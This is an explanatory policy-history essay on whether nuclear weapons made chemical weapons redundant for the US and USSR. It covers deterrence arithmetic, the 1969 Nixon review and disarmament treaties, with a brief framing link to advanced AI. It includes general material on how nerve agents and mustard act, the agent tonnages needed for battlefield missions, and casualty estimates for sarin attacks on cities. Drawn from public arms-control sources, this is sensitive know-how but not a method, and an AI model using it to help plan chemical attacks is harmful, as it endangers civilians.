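# Did Nuclear Weapons Make Chemical Weapons Redundant for the Great Powers, and Could Anything Do the Same to Advanced AI?

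## What does the argument claim, and what were the two kinds of weapon?

Chemical weapons injure or kill through the toxicity of a chemical. Armies first used them on a large scale in the First World War, and during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union held by far the largest stockpiles that any state has since declared. Both governments later agreed to give up their chemical weapons. Russia, which inherited the Soviet stockpile, destroyed the last of it in 2017, and the United States finished destroying its own in 2023, but both countries kept their nuclear weapons.

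One explanation for these facts, the redundancy argument, is that the great powers could give up poison gas because nuclear weapons did the same job better, while states without nuclear weapons kept gas as a cheap substitute, a "poor man's atomic bomb". The argument carries a general lesson that governments will give up a dangerous technology more readily when they have something else that does its job. If the lesson is sound, it bears on advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems at or beyond the 2026 frontier that can do a wide range of skilled work. Whether it is sound depends a good deal on what gas was for.

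### Gas and the bomb

"Gas" is a loose name, since the agents that mattered most in the Cold War are liquids that spread as droplets or vapour. Mustard, an oily liquid, irritates the skin, eyes and airways, then poisons the cells it touches, raising blisters that look like severe burns. *Chemical Warfare Agents*, a profile from the UN's disaster-risk office, lists blindness and permanent lung damage as common results. Mustard seldom kills unless inhaled, according to course material from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, but recovery is long and painful and requires intensive nursing. The liquid can stay on the ground for weeks. It soaks through clothing, so a mask alone is not enough protection.

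Nerve agents, such as sarin and VX, kill far more readily. They block the enzyme that switches off the signal from a nerve to a muscle. The muscles keep contracting, the victim convulses, paralysis sets in and breathing stops. Sarin evaporates quickly and acts mainly through the lungs. VX is thick, enters through the skin and can make a runway or a strip of ground dangerous for days. An agent like sarin therefore suits troops who plan to overrun a position, while one like VX is more useful for keeping an enemy off it.

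The Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), written for the US Congress, is a useful public source on delivery and quantities. In the First World War, armies first let chlorine and phosgene drift from tanks on the ground, and later fired mustard in artillery shells. By the Cold War, the two superpowers were putting gas into spray tanks, bombs, rockets, land mines, shells and the warheads of short-range missiles.

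A few drops of nerve agent can kill a person, but an army needs tonnes of it because most of what a shell or spray tank releases never reaches anybody. Wind carries it off or thins it out, rain washes some of it away, and much of the rest lands on empty ground. The Office of Technology Assessment published estimates adapted from a 1991 book by the defence analyst Victor Utgoff. A surprise sarin attack on an infantry position of 1.3 square kilometres would take 216 rockets carrying about 1.7 tonnes of agent. Keeping a 300-metre-deep strip of VX in front of a 60-kilometre defensive line for three days would take 65 tonnes, in roughly 13,000 artillery shells. Missions of this size help explain stockpiles of tens of thousands of tonnes.

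Masks, suits and warning cut deaths from gas so sharply that it can kill fewer well-protected troops than ordinary explosives would. But soldiers in protective gear work slowly and fight badly, so a gas attack, or even the expectation of one, can delay an army that loses few men to it.

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and can be more than a million times as powerful as the same weight of conventional explosive. It kills by blast, heat and radiation, and can scatter radioactive fallout over an area much larger than the one it flattens. One bomb can do damage that would otherwise take thousands of planeloads of munitions. It wrecks buildings, runways and tanks, which gas leaves intact for whoever holds the ground afterwards. Gas masks don't protect against the blast, and the weather affects the result much less than it does with gas.

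Nuclear weapons are also much harder to make. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the cheapest way to make one bomb a year openly would cost about $200 million, and that a larger secret programme would cost ten to fifty times as much. An arsenal of several hundred tons of gas would cost tens of millions of dollars. That gap is a large part of why people came to think of gas as the poor man's bomb.

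Biological weapons, which spread a disease-causing organism or a toxin, are a separate category from chemical weapons. The distinction, which writers often ignore, matters here because the great powers treated the two differently. In 1969, for example, the United States renounced its biological weapons but kept its chemical weapons.

### Deterrence, retaliation in kind and three treaties

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that would harm the actor more than the act would benefit them. One possible response to a gas attack is retaliation in kind, which means answering gas with gas. After reports that Japanese troops were using gas in China, President Franklin Roosevelt warned in his *Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas* (1942) that if Japan continued, "retaliation in kind and in full measure will be meted out". A year later, he said that the United States would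 not use such weapons unless its enemies used them first, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Geneva Protocol*.

A state can also try to deter gas attacks with other threats, such as heavier conventional bombing or a nuclear strike. The nuclear threat is far more frightening, but it may be harder to believe, since the attacker can doubt that anyone would start a nuclear war over a few contaminated airfields.

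The law on these weapons comes mainly from three treaties. The 1925 Geneva Protocol forbids its parties to use chemical or bacteriological weapons against one another in war, but leaves them free to make and store both. Zanders explains in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) that it works as a contract, so a party attacked with gas may reply with gas. Britain, France and the Soviet Union said so when they joined.

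The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, making and holding biological and toxin weapons. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, it was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 189 members but no body to carry out inspections.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans making, holding and using chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. It also provides for inspections, including the surprise "challenge" inspections described in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. Members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, so even a state that has just suffered a gas attack may not retaliate in kind.

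(OPCW is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the body in The Hague that carries out the treaty.)

Joining the 1993 Convention was a much bigger step for a defence ministry than signing the Geneva Protocol. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *Geneva Protocol*, the Protocol with all its reservations amounted to a no-first-use agreement. A government could sign it and keep a stockpile as insurance. To join the Convention, it had to give up the stockpile and trust that something else would discourage an enemy from using gas. Supporters of the redundancy argument think that, for the great powers, nuclear weapons did this.

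### The argument in five premises

A job, in what follows, is a specific purpose for which a state holds a weapon or a technology, such as deterring gas attacks or slowing an army. A substitute is something else that does a given job at least as well, at a cost the state accepts. Nuclear weapons might be a substitute for gas in one job and useless in another, so the question has to be put job by job. With that understood, the argument runs:

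1. Gas had certain jobs.
2. Nuclear weapons did those jobs better.
3. This is why Washington and Moscow could give gas up.
4. States without nuclear weapons lacked the substitute and kept gas.
5. So a ban on a technology is easier to reach when its strongest holders have a substitute.

If gas had real jobs (premise 1), then war plans, training and munitions orders should show that officers relied on it for specific tasks. The missions in Utgoff's estimates show only that such jobs are conceivable. If the stockpiles survived out of habit, or because the services that ran them lobbied to keep them, that would count against the premise. Nuclear weapons would then have had no jobs to take over, and we wouldn't need them to explain the end of gas. This is plausible, since the Office of Technology Assessment thought that in some battles gas might achieve no more than the same weight of high explosive,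 even against unprotected people.

If premise 2 is true, planners who had both weapons should have chosen the nuclear one, and gas should have lost its place in their plans as nuclear weapons multiplied. The premise fails for any task in which using a nuclear weapon would do too much harm to the side that used it. An army defending a town does not want to flatten it, and an army about to advance does not want fallout on the road ahead. Above all, a nuclear strike risks nuclear retaliation. If planners kept asking for gas because it gave them an option short of a nuclear strike, then gas had at least one use for which nuclear weapons were no substitute.

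Premise 3 is a claim about causes, and it doesn't follow from premise 2. Nuclear weapons could have been better than gas at every job without being the reason anyone gave gas up. If they were the reason, we would expect officials to have said so in their private papers and to have given up gas fairly soon after nuclear weapons became plentiful. A long delay would count against the premise, as would records showing that the officials who made the decision were worried about something else, such as the expense of storing old munitions or the chances of a treaty.

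The timing raises another problem for the argument. Around the end of the Cold War, both superpowers began to withdraw most of their tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range types aimed at each other's armies. These look like the natural substitute for gas on the battlefield, yet they were leaving service in the same years as the gas they had supposedly replaced. A defender of the argument can reply that the long-range weapons remained and that their threat was enough. That may be right about deterring gas attacks, but the threat of long-range weapons could not replace gas for slowing an army or closing an airfield.

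If premise 4 is true, gas programmes should be found mainly in states without nuclear weapons, especially those with nuclear-armed enemies, and a state that gets the bomb should lose interest in gas. Evidence against it would include nuclear powers that kept building gas weapons and many non-nuclear states that never wanted them. Poor Toulabi's *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (2021), a political science dissertation, rejects the idea, as its title suggests.

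The declared stocks cannot settle the matter, since some states had abandoned their weapons earlier and others never joined the Convention, but they give a rough idea of who held the most. The Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance* lists 40,000 tonnes for Russia and 27,771 for the United States. OPCW (2023) put the total that all members declared and destroyed at 72,304 tonnes. The two countries with the most nuclear weapons therefore held about 94 percent of the declared total.

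Premise 5 generalises from very few cases, so it would be a modest conclusion even if everything above it were true. If it holds, we would expect governments to keep weapons they cannot replace. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, writes that they, unlike chemical weapons, "still have justification as deterrents". The premise is only that a substitute makes a ban easier, so a successful ban on something that its strongest holders valued and could not replace would weaken it without refuting it. A weapon that states refused to give up despite having a good substitute would also weaken it, and gas looks like such a weapon for most of the Cold War.

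### Timeline, 1945 to 2023

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and in 1990 the two superpowers signed an agreement to destroy most of their gas. For the 41 years in between, each held both kinds of weapon. The gas lasted decades longer because destroying it safely was slow. The American stock took more than 30 years to destroy, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster.

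- **1945:** The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- **1949:** The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- **1950s to 1980s:** Both sides deploy thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, and keep gas munitions of many types alongside them.
- **1969:** President Richard Nixon renounces biological weapons outright. For lethal gas he reaffirms only that the United States will not use it first, and he extends that pledge to incapacitating chemicals.
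- **1972:** The Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature.
- **1975:** The Biological Weapons Convention enters into force. The United States ratifies the Geneva Protocol, fifty years after the signing.
- **1989:** In Paris, 149 states condemn the use of chemical weapons after Iraq's gas attacks in its war with Iran. Later that year Washington and Moscow agree in Wyoming to exchange data on their stocks and try out methods of verification, steps that the US government summary *Chemical Weapons Convention* presents as groundwork for the treaty.
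- **1990:** The two governments sign a bilateral agreement to stop making gas and destroy most of what they hold.
- **1993:** The Chemical Weapons Convention opens for signature.
- **1997:** The Chemical Weapons Convention enters into force.
- **2017:** Russia destroys the last of its declared stock.
- **2023:** On 7 July, at a plant in Kentucky, the United States destroys the last munition in its declared stock, which is also the last in any member's.

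## Which jobs of chemical weapons could nuclear weapons do?

A government could want gas for at least four jobs: killing people in cities, deterring an enemy from using gas, hampering enemy troops, and attacking an opponent who cannot retaliate. Nuclear weapons are destructive enough to do nearly anything gas can do, so the doubts are mostly about the consequences of using them.

### Killing people in cities

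Nuclear weapons are far better than chemical weapons for attacking cities. Fetter's *Ballistic Missiles and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1991) compares the warheads that a missile with a one-tonne payload could deliver against a large city with about 3,000 people per square kilometre.

| Warhead | Deaths without civil defence | Deaths with effective civil defence |
|---|---|---|
| High explosive, 1 tonne | 5 | 2 |
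| Sarin, 300 kilograms | 200 to 3,000 | 20 to 300 |
| Nuclear, 20 kilotons | 40,000 | 20,000 |

The nuclear warhead kills between 13 and 200 times as many people as the sarin in an unprepared city, and roughly 70 to 1,000 times as many in a well-prepared one.

Fetter based the figure for high explosive on the German V-2 missiles of the Second World War, 518 of which hit London and killed 2,754 people. He based the nuclear figure on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. For sarin, he had to model a drifting cloud, assuming that about half the agent leaves the warhead as a mist fine enough to breathe in. The range for sarin is so wide because the area over which the missile kills people depends on the weather. That area is 6 to 10 hectares on a sunny day with a light breeze or an overcast day with more wind, and about 100 hectares on a clear, calm night, when the air near the ground hardly mixes with the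 air above.

He also assumed that civil defence halves the deaths from explosives, nuclear ones included, and cuts the deaths from gas to a tenth. So large a cut would take a very good programme. Shutting the windows helps little unless people air the house as soon as the cloud has passed, because otherwise they breathe in about the same dose more slowly.

The Office of Technology Assessment estimated an even wider gap for missiles. In a city with 3,000 to 10,000 people per square kilometre, on an overcast day with a moderate wind, a missile carrying 300 kilograms of sarin would kill 60 to 200 people. A bomb as powerful as Hiroshima's would kill 23,000 to 80,000, about 400 times as many. Gas is more effective when an aircraft sprays it in a long line. A tonne of sarin delivered that way would kill 400 to 800 people in the same weather and 3,000 to 8,000 on a clear, calm night. All these figures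 are rough. At the lower density and in much the same weather, Fetter's estimate of deaths from a sarin missile is about three times the Office's.

In theory, gas delivered by enough aircraft could kill as many people as a small nuclear weapon. In one of Utgoff's estimates, eight F-16s deliver 7.2 tonnes of VX to a densely populated city and kill about 125,000 people, assuming ideal conditions and no protection. A government with nuclear weapons would have little reason to mount such a large gas attack.

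But the superpowers don't seem to have wanted gas for this. Meselson and Robinson (1980), in *Chemical Warfare and Chemical Disarmament*, wrote that the existing weapons were not designed for strategic attack, and that military doctrine did not envisage deliberate gas attacks on civilians. They still thought a chemical war in Europe could cause millions of civilian casualties, because clouds aimed at troops would drift downwind. The death tolls that make the bomb look like an overwhelming replacement for gas mostly concern strategic attack, a job that gas hardly had.

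### Deterring a gas attack

A crude measure of how well a threat deters is the harm the reply would do multiplied by the chance that the reply comes. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Suppose an attacker expects that using gas would bring retaliation in kind with probability 0.9, and that the retaliation would do him 5 units of harm. His expected harm is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 units. Now suppose the defender has no gas, but has nuclear weapons that would do the attacker 1,000 units of harm. The nuclear threat deters him equally well if he puts the probability of nuclear retaliation at 4.5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0045, or about one chance in 222, so it can deter him even when he is almost sure that the defender is bluffing.

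There is a case for setting the cost of retaliation in kind as low as 5. The side that uses gas first may catch its enemy without masks, but its own troops will already be wearing theirs when the reply comes. Meselson and Robinson set out the argument that a limited reply would mainly force the attacker to take stricter precautions, which he might accept in return for the initial gain. A heavier reply, or one aimed far behind the front, would hurt him more, but it would also risk starting the nuclear war that the defender was trying to avoid.

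The calculation so far favours nuclear weapons, but it assumes that a nuclear reply is equally likely after every attack. An attacker might well expect one after gassing a whole army group, but after contaminating two airfields he might put the chance at 0.0005 or treat it as zero, especially if he has nuclear weapons of his own and could answer in turn. At 0.0005 his expected loss is half a unit, so an attack worth 2 units to him looks worthwhile. The threat of retaliation in kind, at 4.5 units, would have deterred it.

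An enemy would have some grounds to doubt a threat to answer gas with nuclear weapons. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button*, studied declassified records of Cold War wargames in which senior American officials faced possible nuclear war. The players held back from launching nuclear weapons, partly because they feared retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. A wargame is very different from a real decision, and the study was about nuclear use in general rather than replies to gas. Still, an enemy could reasonably expect officials who hesitated in a game to hesitate in a real war. A president can make the threat more believable by committing himself to it in public, but Sagan (2000) argued that this also makes him more likely to carry it out.

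A nuclear power may still be better off without gas, because having it may change what the enemy expects. A defender without gas has to answer an attack with conventional or nuclear weapons. If the defender has gas, the attacker may expect it to choose that milder reply over nuclear weapons. Meselson and Robinson described the worry that the Soviet Union would read new chemical weapons in Europe as a sign of "diminished resolve to use nuclear weapons". In that case, the new weapons might help NATO deter chemical attacks but weaken its ability to deter war.

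With the same invented numbers, the attacker's expected loss is 1,000*q* if the defender has no gas and 4.5 + 1,000*r* if he has some, where *q* and *r* are the chances of a nuclear reply in each case. Holding gas therefore strengthens deterrence only if it lowers the chance of a nuclear reply by less than 0.0045.

Suppose *q* is 0.01 for a large attack, and holding gas reduces the chance to 0.002. The expected cost then falls from 10 units to 6.5, so the defender does better with gas. For the attack on two airfields, *q* was only 0.0005. Even if holding gas reduces the chance to zero, the expected cost rises from 0.5 units to 4.5, so the defender would have done better without it.

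Nuclear weapons seem to be a good substitute for gas in deterring large gas attacks, but a poor one in deterring small ones. In 1969, American officials disagreed about whether nuclear weapons could replace gas as a deterrent, and both sides could have been right about attacks of different sizes. Nobody could measure the probabilities, which may be why the argument never ended.

### Hampering troops and denying ground

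Soldiers who fear gas have to work in masks, gloves and heavy suits, and how much this slows them is uncertain. Meselson and Robinson reported estimates ranging from almost nothing to more than 30 percent. The low figure came from a British exercise in Germany, where ground and air crews in full protection prepared aircraft for their next flights. The high one came from Pentagon testimony about unspecified front-line tasks. The NSSM 192 Ad Hoc Group, a panel of American defence, diplomatic and intelligence officials, assumed in its 1974 paper on the US chemical weapons posture that even "adequate" protection would reduce the performance of individuals and units by about 20 percent.

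These numbers are somewhat suspect. *Chemical Warfare* (1983), by the US Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that most arguments on the subject had no empirical basis. Meselson's *Comments on the Defense Science Board (DSB) Chemical Warfare Panel Report* (1981) argued that the panel, which advised the Pentagon, had overestimated the effect of gas on protected forces. But even a 10 percent loss across a whole army could help an attacker considerably.

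The burden also varied with the equipment and the weather. American suits let sweat through and caused little heat stress at the temperatures usual in central Europe. Soviet suits were rubberised, so a soldier could wear one for about four hours at 16°C before heat became dangerous, and for less than half an hour above 21°C. In summer, American retaliation with gas might therefore have hampered Soviet infantry more than Soviet gas hampered the Americans. However, the Soviet army was also fitting its vehicles with filtered air so that crews could do without masks.

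The threat of a nuclear strike can hamper troops too. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that it may force an army to spread out its men and tanks, which makes it harder to mass for an attack. That is a serious handicap, but it is different from the handicap imposed by the chemical threat, which can make a mechanic work in rubber gloves. An enemy who fears both weapons faces both handicaps, so the nuclear threat doesn't make the chemical one pointless.

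Chemical and nuclear weapons are more closely matched at denying ground. In another of Utgoff's estimates, a single F-16 flying six sorties could immobilise an air base of two square kilometres for three days with VX. One of Fetter's 20-kiloton warheads would kill people over about ten square kilometres and wreck the base as well. The warhead is more destructive, but VX would better suit an attacker who wants to use the runway the following week or has to send his own troops past it, because VX would hinder him only for days or weeks.

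The closest substitute for VX in denying ground to an enemy may have been a conventional weapon. Meselson and Robinson pointed to the many kinds of mine that aircraft or artillery could scatter over an area. If such mines replaced gas for this job, then they, rather than nuclear weapons, made gas less necessary.

A declassified American report also gives some evidence of how planners who had both weapons meant to use them. According to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), Soviet doctrine gave gas several tasks of its own. Gas suited targets that the attacker did not want to destroy physically. It was especially useful in mountains, where precise shelling and bombing are difficult, and wherever terrain or fortifications shielded people from blast.

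The officials also had "good indications" that Soviet plans for a general nuclear war called for about a third of the warheads on ground-launched tactical missiles and rockets to be chemical. If that was right, it counts against the redundancy argument. Fear of crossing the nuclear threshold could not explain a preference for gas in a war that was already nuclear, so Soviet planners must have thought that gas would do some things better than nuclear weapons, or at least that it was worth having as well.

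The evidence is second-hand, however, and American agencies disagreed even about whether they could describe the size of the Soviet stockpile. The NSSM 192 Ad Hoc Group reported that the US military, by contrast, expected gas to have limited effect on the overall situation once nuclear weapons were in use, although it would keep some tactical value. The group's arms control representative thought nuclear weapons would dominate the battlefield so completely that gas would make no difference to the outcome.

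### The middle option

Suppose Soviet forces had used gas in an otherwise conventional invasion of West Germany. NATO troops would have been fighting in protective suits, while the attackers, who faced no gas attacks themselves, could have taken theirs off wherever their own gas had cleared. *Why NATO Needs a Conventional Defense*, a 1980s article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described this imbalance, saying that even the best suits made NATO troops 30 percent less efficient and that the alliance's ageing chemical weapons imposed no similar burden on the other side.

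NATO could have accepted the handicap, fought harder with conventional weapons, or used tactical nuclear weapons. With an adequate stock of gas, it could also have forced the attackers into protective suits. This was the "middle option", a war fought with conventional weapons and gas but without nuclear weapons. The staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, used the phrase in an October 1969 summary and treated the option as the basic rationale for keeping lethal gas.

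Nuclear weapons could not supply this option, however powerful they were, because the defender wanted a reply that would not turn the war into a nuclear one. Smaller nuclear weapons had the same problem. Some tactical nuclear weapons had yields below one kiloton, and a careful strike with one might have killed fewer people than a large gas attack. But both sides would have known that someone had used a nuclear weapon, and neither could have been sure where the other would stop.

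The defence and intelligence representatives on the NSSM 192 panel valued the option of using gas highly. They argued that an adequate stock of gas would make tactical nuclear weapons less necessary after a chemical attack, and that giving gas up could make a war turn nuclear sooner. The State Department and the arms control agency were not convinced that only gas or nuclear weapons could redress the balance. The arms control representative believed that a stronger conventional response would be enough if American and allied troops had better protection. On that view, better protective suits and more conventional firepower could replace gas as an option short of nuclear weapons.

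The option also depended on supplies that the United States did not have in place. In 1974 it kept 440 tonnes of agent in West Germany. Military planners estimated that a division fighting with gas would use 8 tonnes a day, so the stock would have lasted 13 to 15 divisions about three days. More could come by air, but the first deliveries would take five to seven days even with high priority, and a full effort would use a quarter of the Air Force's strategic airlift. The panel warned that unless the United States and its allies fixed such shortages and improved their poor defences, tactical nuclear weapons might be their only effective response to a large gas attack.

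A more basic doubt was whether such a war would ever happen. The National Security Council staff complained in 1969 that nobody had properly addressed how likely it was. Soviet writings usually described gas being used in a war that had already gone nuclear, although the defence and intelligence representatives in 1974 cited two sources to the contrary. If the Soviet Union would have used gas only alongside nuclear weapons, the middle option was meant for an attack that would not have happened. Nuclear weapons could not replace gas in a limited chemical war, but the need to fight one may have been largely theoretical.

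### Attacking an opponent who cannot answer

Most uses of lethal gas between the First World War and 1969 were against opponents who could not reply in kind. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group listed Italy's war in Ethiopia, Japan's in China and Egypt's intervention in Yemen. In the 1980s Iraq used gas against Iranian troops who had little protection, and Iran used gas itself only late in the war. The Office of Technology Assessment quoted the defence analyst Anthony Cordesman, who attributed less than 5 percent of the war's more than one million casualties to gas but thought it had a critical effect on Iranian morale by late 1987. The Office itself was more cautious and saw no clear proof of an effect on civilians.

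A nuclear weapon would do far more damage to a weak opponent than a chemical one, and if the victim had no nuclear-armed ally, the attacker could expect no nuclear reply. But the attacker would face political obstacles to using one, and in a small war it often wants the place intact. American troops in Vietnam used tear gas, which Washington regarded as outside the Geneva Protocol, to drive enemy soldiers out of bunkers and caves. Otherwise they would have had to pound the position with explosives or send men in with rifles and bayonets. Commanders also valued tear gas because it spared housing and let them take prisoners where fighters and civilians were mixed together. They used 1,600 tons of it in 18 months. Tear gas is far milder than sarin, but it could do a specific job that even the smallest nuclear weapon could not, which was to get soldiers out of a cave alive.

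The United States had already renounced using lethal gas against weak opponents by promising not to use it first. The National Security Council staff saw one-sided use against "third world" forces as the only likely military advantage of incapacitating chemicals, which are meant to disable people temporarily, but the United States had no effective weapon of that kind. So nuclear weapons did not replace gas against weak opponents, and such use was not Washington's official reason for keeping its lethal stockpile.

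Premise 2, that nuclear weapons did the jobs of gas better, is therefore right about killing city populations and probably right about deterring large gas attacks. It fails for small attacks, for hampering troops without starting a nuclear war, and for one-sided use. For denying ground, it depends on whether the attacker is willing to destroy the area and risk nuclear retaliation. The American stockpile suggests that these battlefield jobs mattered most. Meselson and Robinson estimated that in 1980 it held about three million artillery shells filled with nerve agent and hundreds of thousands of VX land mines, but only several thousand aerial bombs and about 1,500 spray tanks.

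## Why did the United States give up germ weapons in 1969 but keep poison gas?

In 1969 the Nixon administration weighed the redundancy argument for both biological (or germ) weapons and gas in a single review. It more or less accepted the argument for germ weapons and gave them up, but it kept gas. Because the same officials made both decisions with the same nuclear arsenal, their papers are the clearest documentary test of premise 3, that nuclear weapons are the reason the great powers could give gas up.

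### A looser policy on gas

In 1950, the year after the first Soviet atomic test, American policy was to use gas only in retaliation. The National Security Council's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 435th NSC Meeting* (1960) records that Gordon Gray, President Dwight Eisenhower's national security adviser, recalled this policy at the meeting.

In March 1956 Eisenhower approved a looser policy, which Mauroni (2014) reprints in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*. The United States would be prepared to use chemical and bacteriological weapons in a general war wherever they made its forces more effective, and the President would decide. An annex to the same policy paper estimated that by about mid-1956 the country could mount a "decisive" nuclear strike on the Soviet Union, meaning one that would either leave the Soviets almost unable to hit back or reduce their civil life to chaos.

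In 1956 the United States widened the conditions for using gas, which is odd if its many nuclear weapons had made gas unnecessary. But the change was less warlike than it looks. During the drafting, Arthur Flemming, who ran the Office of Defense Mobilization, pointed out that the old policy had allowed use only in retaliation. Eisenhower replied that the main purpose of the new paragraph was to encourage research.

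By August 1959 the policy no longer mentioned general war, so in principle it covered smaller conflicts too. That summer Maurice Stans, the budget director, had complained that the country was spending too much on chemical and biological weapons if it did not mean to use them, and too little if it did.

The Pentagon answered in February 1960 with a presentation by Herbert York, its research director, and General Lyman Lemnitzer, the Army's chief of staff. They had high hopes for agents that would disable people for a time without killing them, including in places where nuclear weapons were not feasible. Lemnitzer offered three imaginary cases:

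- In northern Laos, aircraft would spread a virus that causes encephalitis over areas held by Communist forces, and parachutists would land three days later.
- At the Panama Canal, helicopters would drive a mob off the locks with tear gas.
- In Kuwait, an aircraft would spray a chemical that laid out guerrillas and their hostages alike for twelve hours.

Nuclear weapons would be unsuitable for any of these purposes. Eisenhower thought the idea was splendid, but he expected an enemy to call it germ warfare and respond with lethal agents.

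The 1959 policy lapsed in January 1963 and nothing comparable replaced it. In 1966 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, proposed wording that said the President did not expect to authorise lethal chemical or biological weapons before an enemy used them, but might authorise incapacitating ones. In 1969 the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group looked for the national policy and found no document that set one out in full. The only public statement by a president was Roosevelt's, from 1943.

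### Why there was a review at all

Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review on 30 April 1969 because he was worried about the structure of the programmes and how they looked to the public. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, shared the concern and advised Nixon to order a study, citing uncertain policy and growing public attention. The order, Kissinger's *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969), asked officials to examine the threat, the usefulness of each type of agent, research aims, the law and the American position on arms control.

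The public had reason to pay attention to chemical and biological weapons. In 1968 an open-air nerve gas test in Utah went wrong and killed 3,000 sheep. The interdepartmental group also listed incidents in the transport, disposal and overseas storage of these weapons, the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and pressure from Congress. Abroad, Britain had proposed a draft treaty banning only biological weapons. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if Washington had no position, according to the summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

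### The case against biological weapons

The United States had little to lose by giving up germ weapons. It had eight aircraft spray devices for biological agents and no missiles to carry them, and the programme cost about $36 million a year. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, who spoke for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told colleagues that the country held no militarily significant quantity of lethal biological agents.

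The National Security Council staff argued for three reasons that lethal biological weapons had no clearly defined military use. The weapons were unreliable and hard to control. They were also of "probable redundancy" in an all-out nuclear exchange. Finally, they were too slow for retaliation, because the victim of an attack would have to notice the outbreak, deliver its own agents, and then wait for the enemy to fall ill. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, estimated the incubation period at perhaps two weeks and the time needed to retaliate at another two.

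So redundancy was one reason among several. The National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969) shows that it came up directly on 30 October, when a committee of senior officials under Kissinger reviewed the draft study. Ronald Spiers of the State Department could imagine using germs first, almost as a strategic weapon, but thought the United States would by then be using nuclear weapons as well. Kissinger asked why anyone would need germs in that case. Vannoy replied that it depended on how much destruction one wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger then asked how he could be sure that an epidemic in Western Europe would not spread to Eastern Europe.

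Vannoy had a better argument, though it doesn't seem to have persuaded anyone. His point was that nuclear weapons could substitute for biological ones only as long as the United States kept its nuclear arsenal. If the superpowers ever agreed to strict limits on nuclear weapons, he said, the United States might face a strong Soviet biological arsenal with nothing to match it.

The other two reasons were weaker than they sound. A footnote to the interdepartmental report gives the Joint Chiefs' view, citing test results as evidence that biological agents could be controlled in anything short of a strategic attack. Jonathan Tucker went further in *Biological warfare*, a 2000 book review in Issues in Science and Technology. He wrote that extensive field trials had shown the agents to be fairly predictable, and that none of those in the American arsenal spread from person to person, so they could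 not have started a global epidemic. But Vincent McRae, from the science adviser's office, told the October meeting that there was little data on how effective the weapons would be, even in an attack on an island. Perhaps the officials in the room did not know the trial results well, or did not trust them.

Slowness was a real defect in a weapon meant for retaliation, but it had not always deterred governments. In the spring of 1944 Winston Churchill asked the United States for 500,000 anthrax bombs, to use against Germany if Hitler attacked Britain with germs. The Americans built a large plant in Indiana to make the anthrax, but it was still being prepared when the war ended. Anthrax was just as slow in 1944 as in 1969, but by 1969 the United States had nuclear weapons, a far surer way to devastate an enemy's cities. One wartime request cannot prove the point, but it suggests that redundancy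 mattered more than its place in a list of three would imply.

The argument that nuclear weapons made germ weapons redundant did not apply to incapacitating germs, which cause a long fever rather than death. Vannoy suggested using one before invading an island. People there would develop a high fever within two to four days and stay ill for a week or more. He conceded that some children, old people and invalids might die. But such a weapon was useful mainly to whoever struck first, and most governments would have considered first use illegal. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep only defensive research.

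### The same argument about gas

The gas programme was much bigger than the germ programme. The United States held about 30,000 tons of agent, including 13,000 tons of mustard. Roughly 18,400 tons were ready for use. Its nerve-agent plants were idle and would have needed nine months to a year to start producing again.

The National Security Council staff estimated that the United States kept enough poison gas in West Germany for about five days of large-scale fighting, while the interdepartmental group estimated six to ten days. Any such figure depends on how many divisions share the stock. There were about 97 tons of ground munitions for each of the five American divisions assigned to NATO, enough for twelve days at the military's planning rate of 8 tons a day per division. Two months into a war, with many more divisions in the field, each would have had about 5 tons, less than a day's worth.

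The officials who drafted the options included the argument that gas was redundant as a deterrent, because nuclear weapons were enough to prevent a gas attack and the threat to use them would be more believable if the United States had no gas. Kissinger's summary for Nixon added that a stock of gas might even invite an attack.

The opposing side argued for the middle option, and added that Washington would have less to offer the Soviet Union in later negotiations if it scrapped its stock unilaterally.

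The records show strikingly little support for abolition. The table lists the positions officials took in October and November, some of which were provisional.

| | Biological weapons | Lethal gas |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Keep the stock and the means to make more | Keep, and enlarge; keep the mustard until something better replaces it |
| Laird | Defensive research only | Keep a smaller stock; destroy the mustard; make no more until binary weapons are ready |
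| State Department | Defensive research only | Follow Laird's plan; let the President decide on making binary weapons |
| Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Defensive research only | Keep until the prospects for binary weapons and arms control are clearer |
| Science adviser | Doubtful value for retaliation | Keep as a deterrent; move to binary weapons |

(A binary weapon holds two much less toxic chemicals that mix in flight to make a nerve agent. Officials expected the first in 1974 at the earliest.)

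Even the government's disarmament agency wanted to keep lethal gas for the time being. The argument that nuclear weapons made gas redundant appeared in several drafts, but no agency used it to call for giving up gas.

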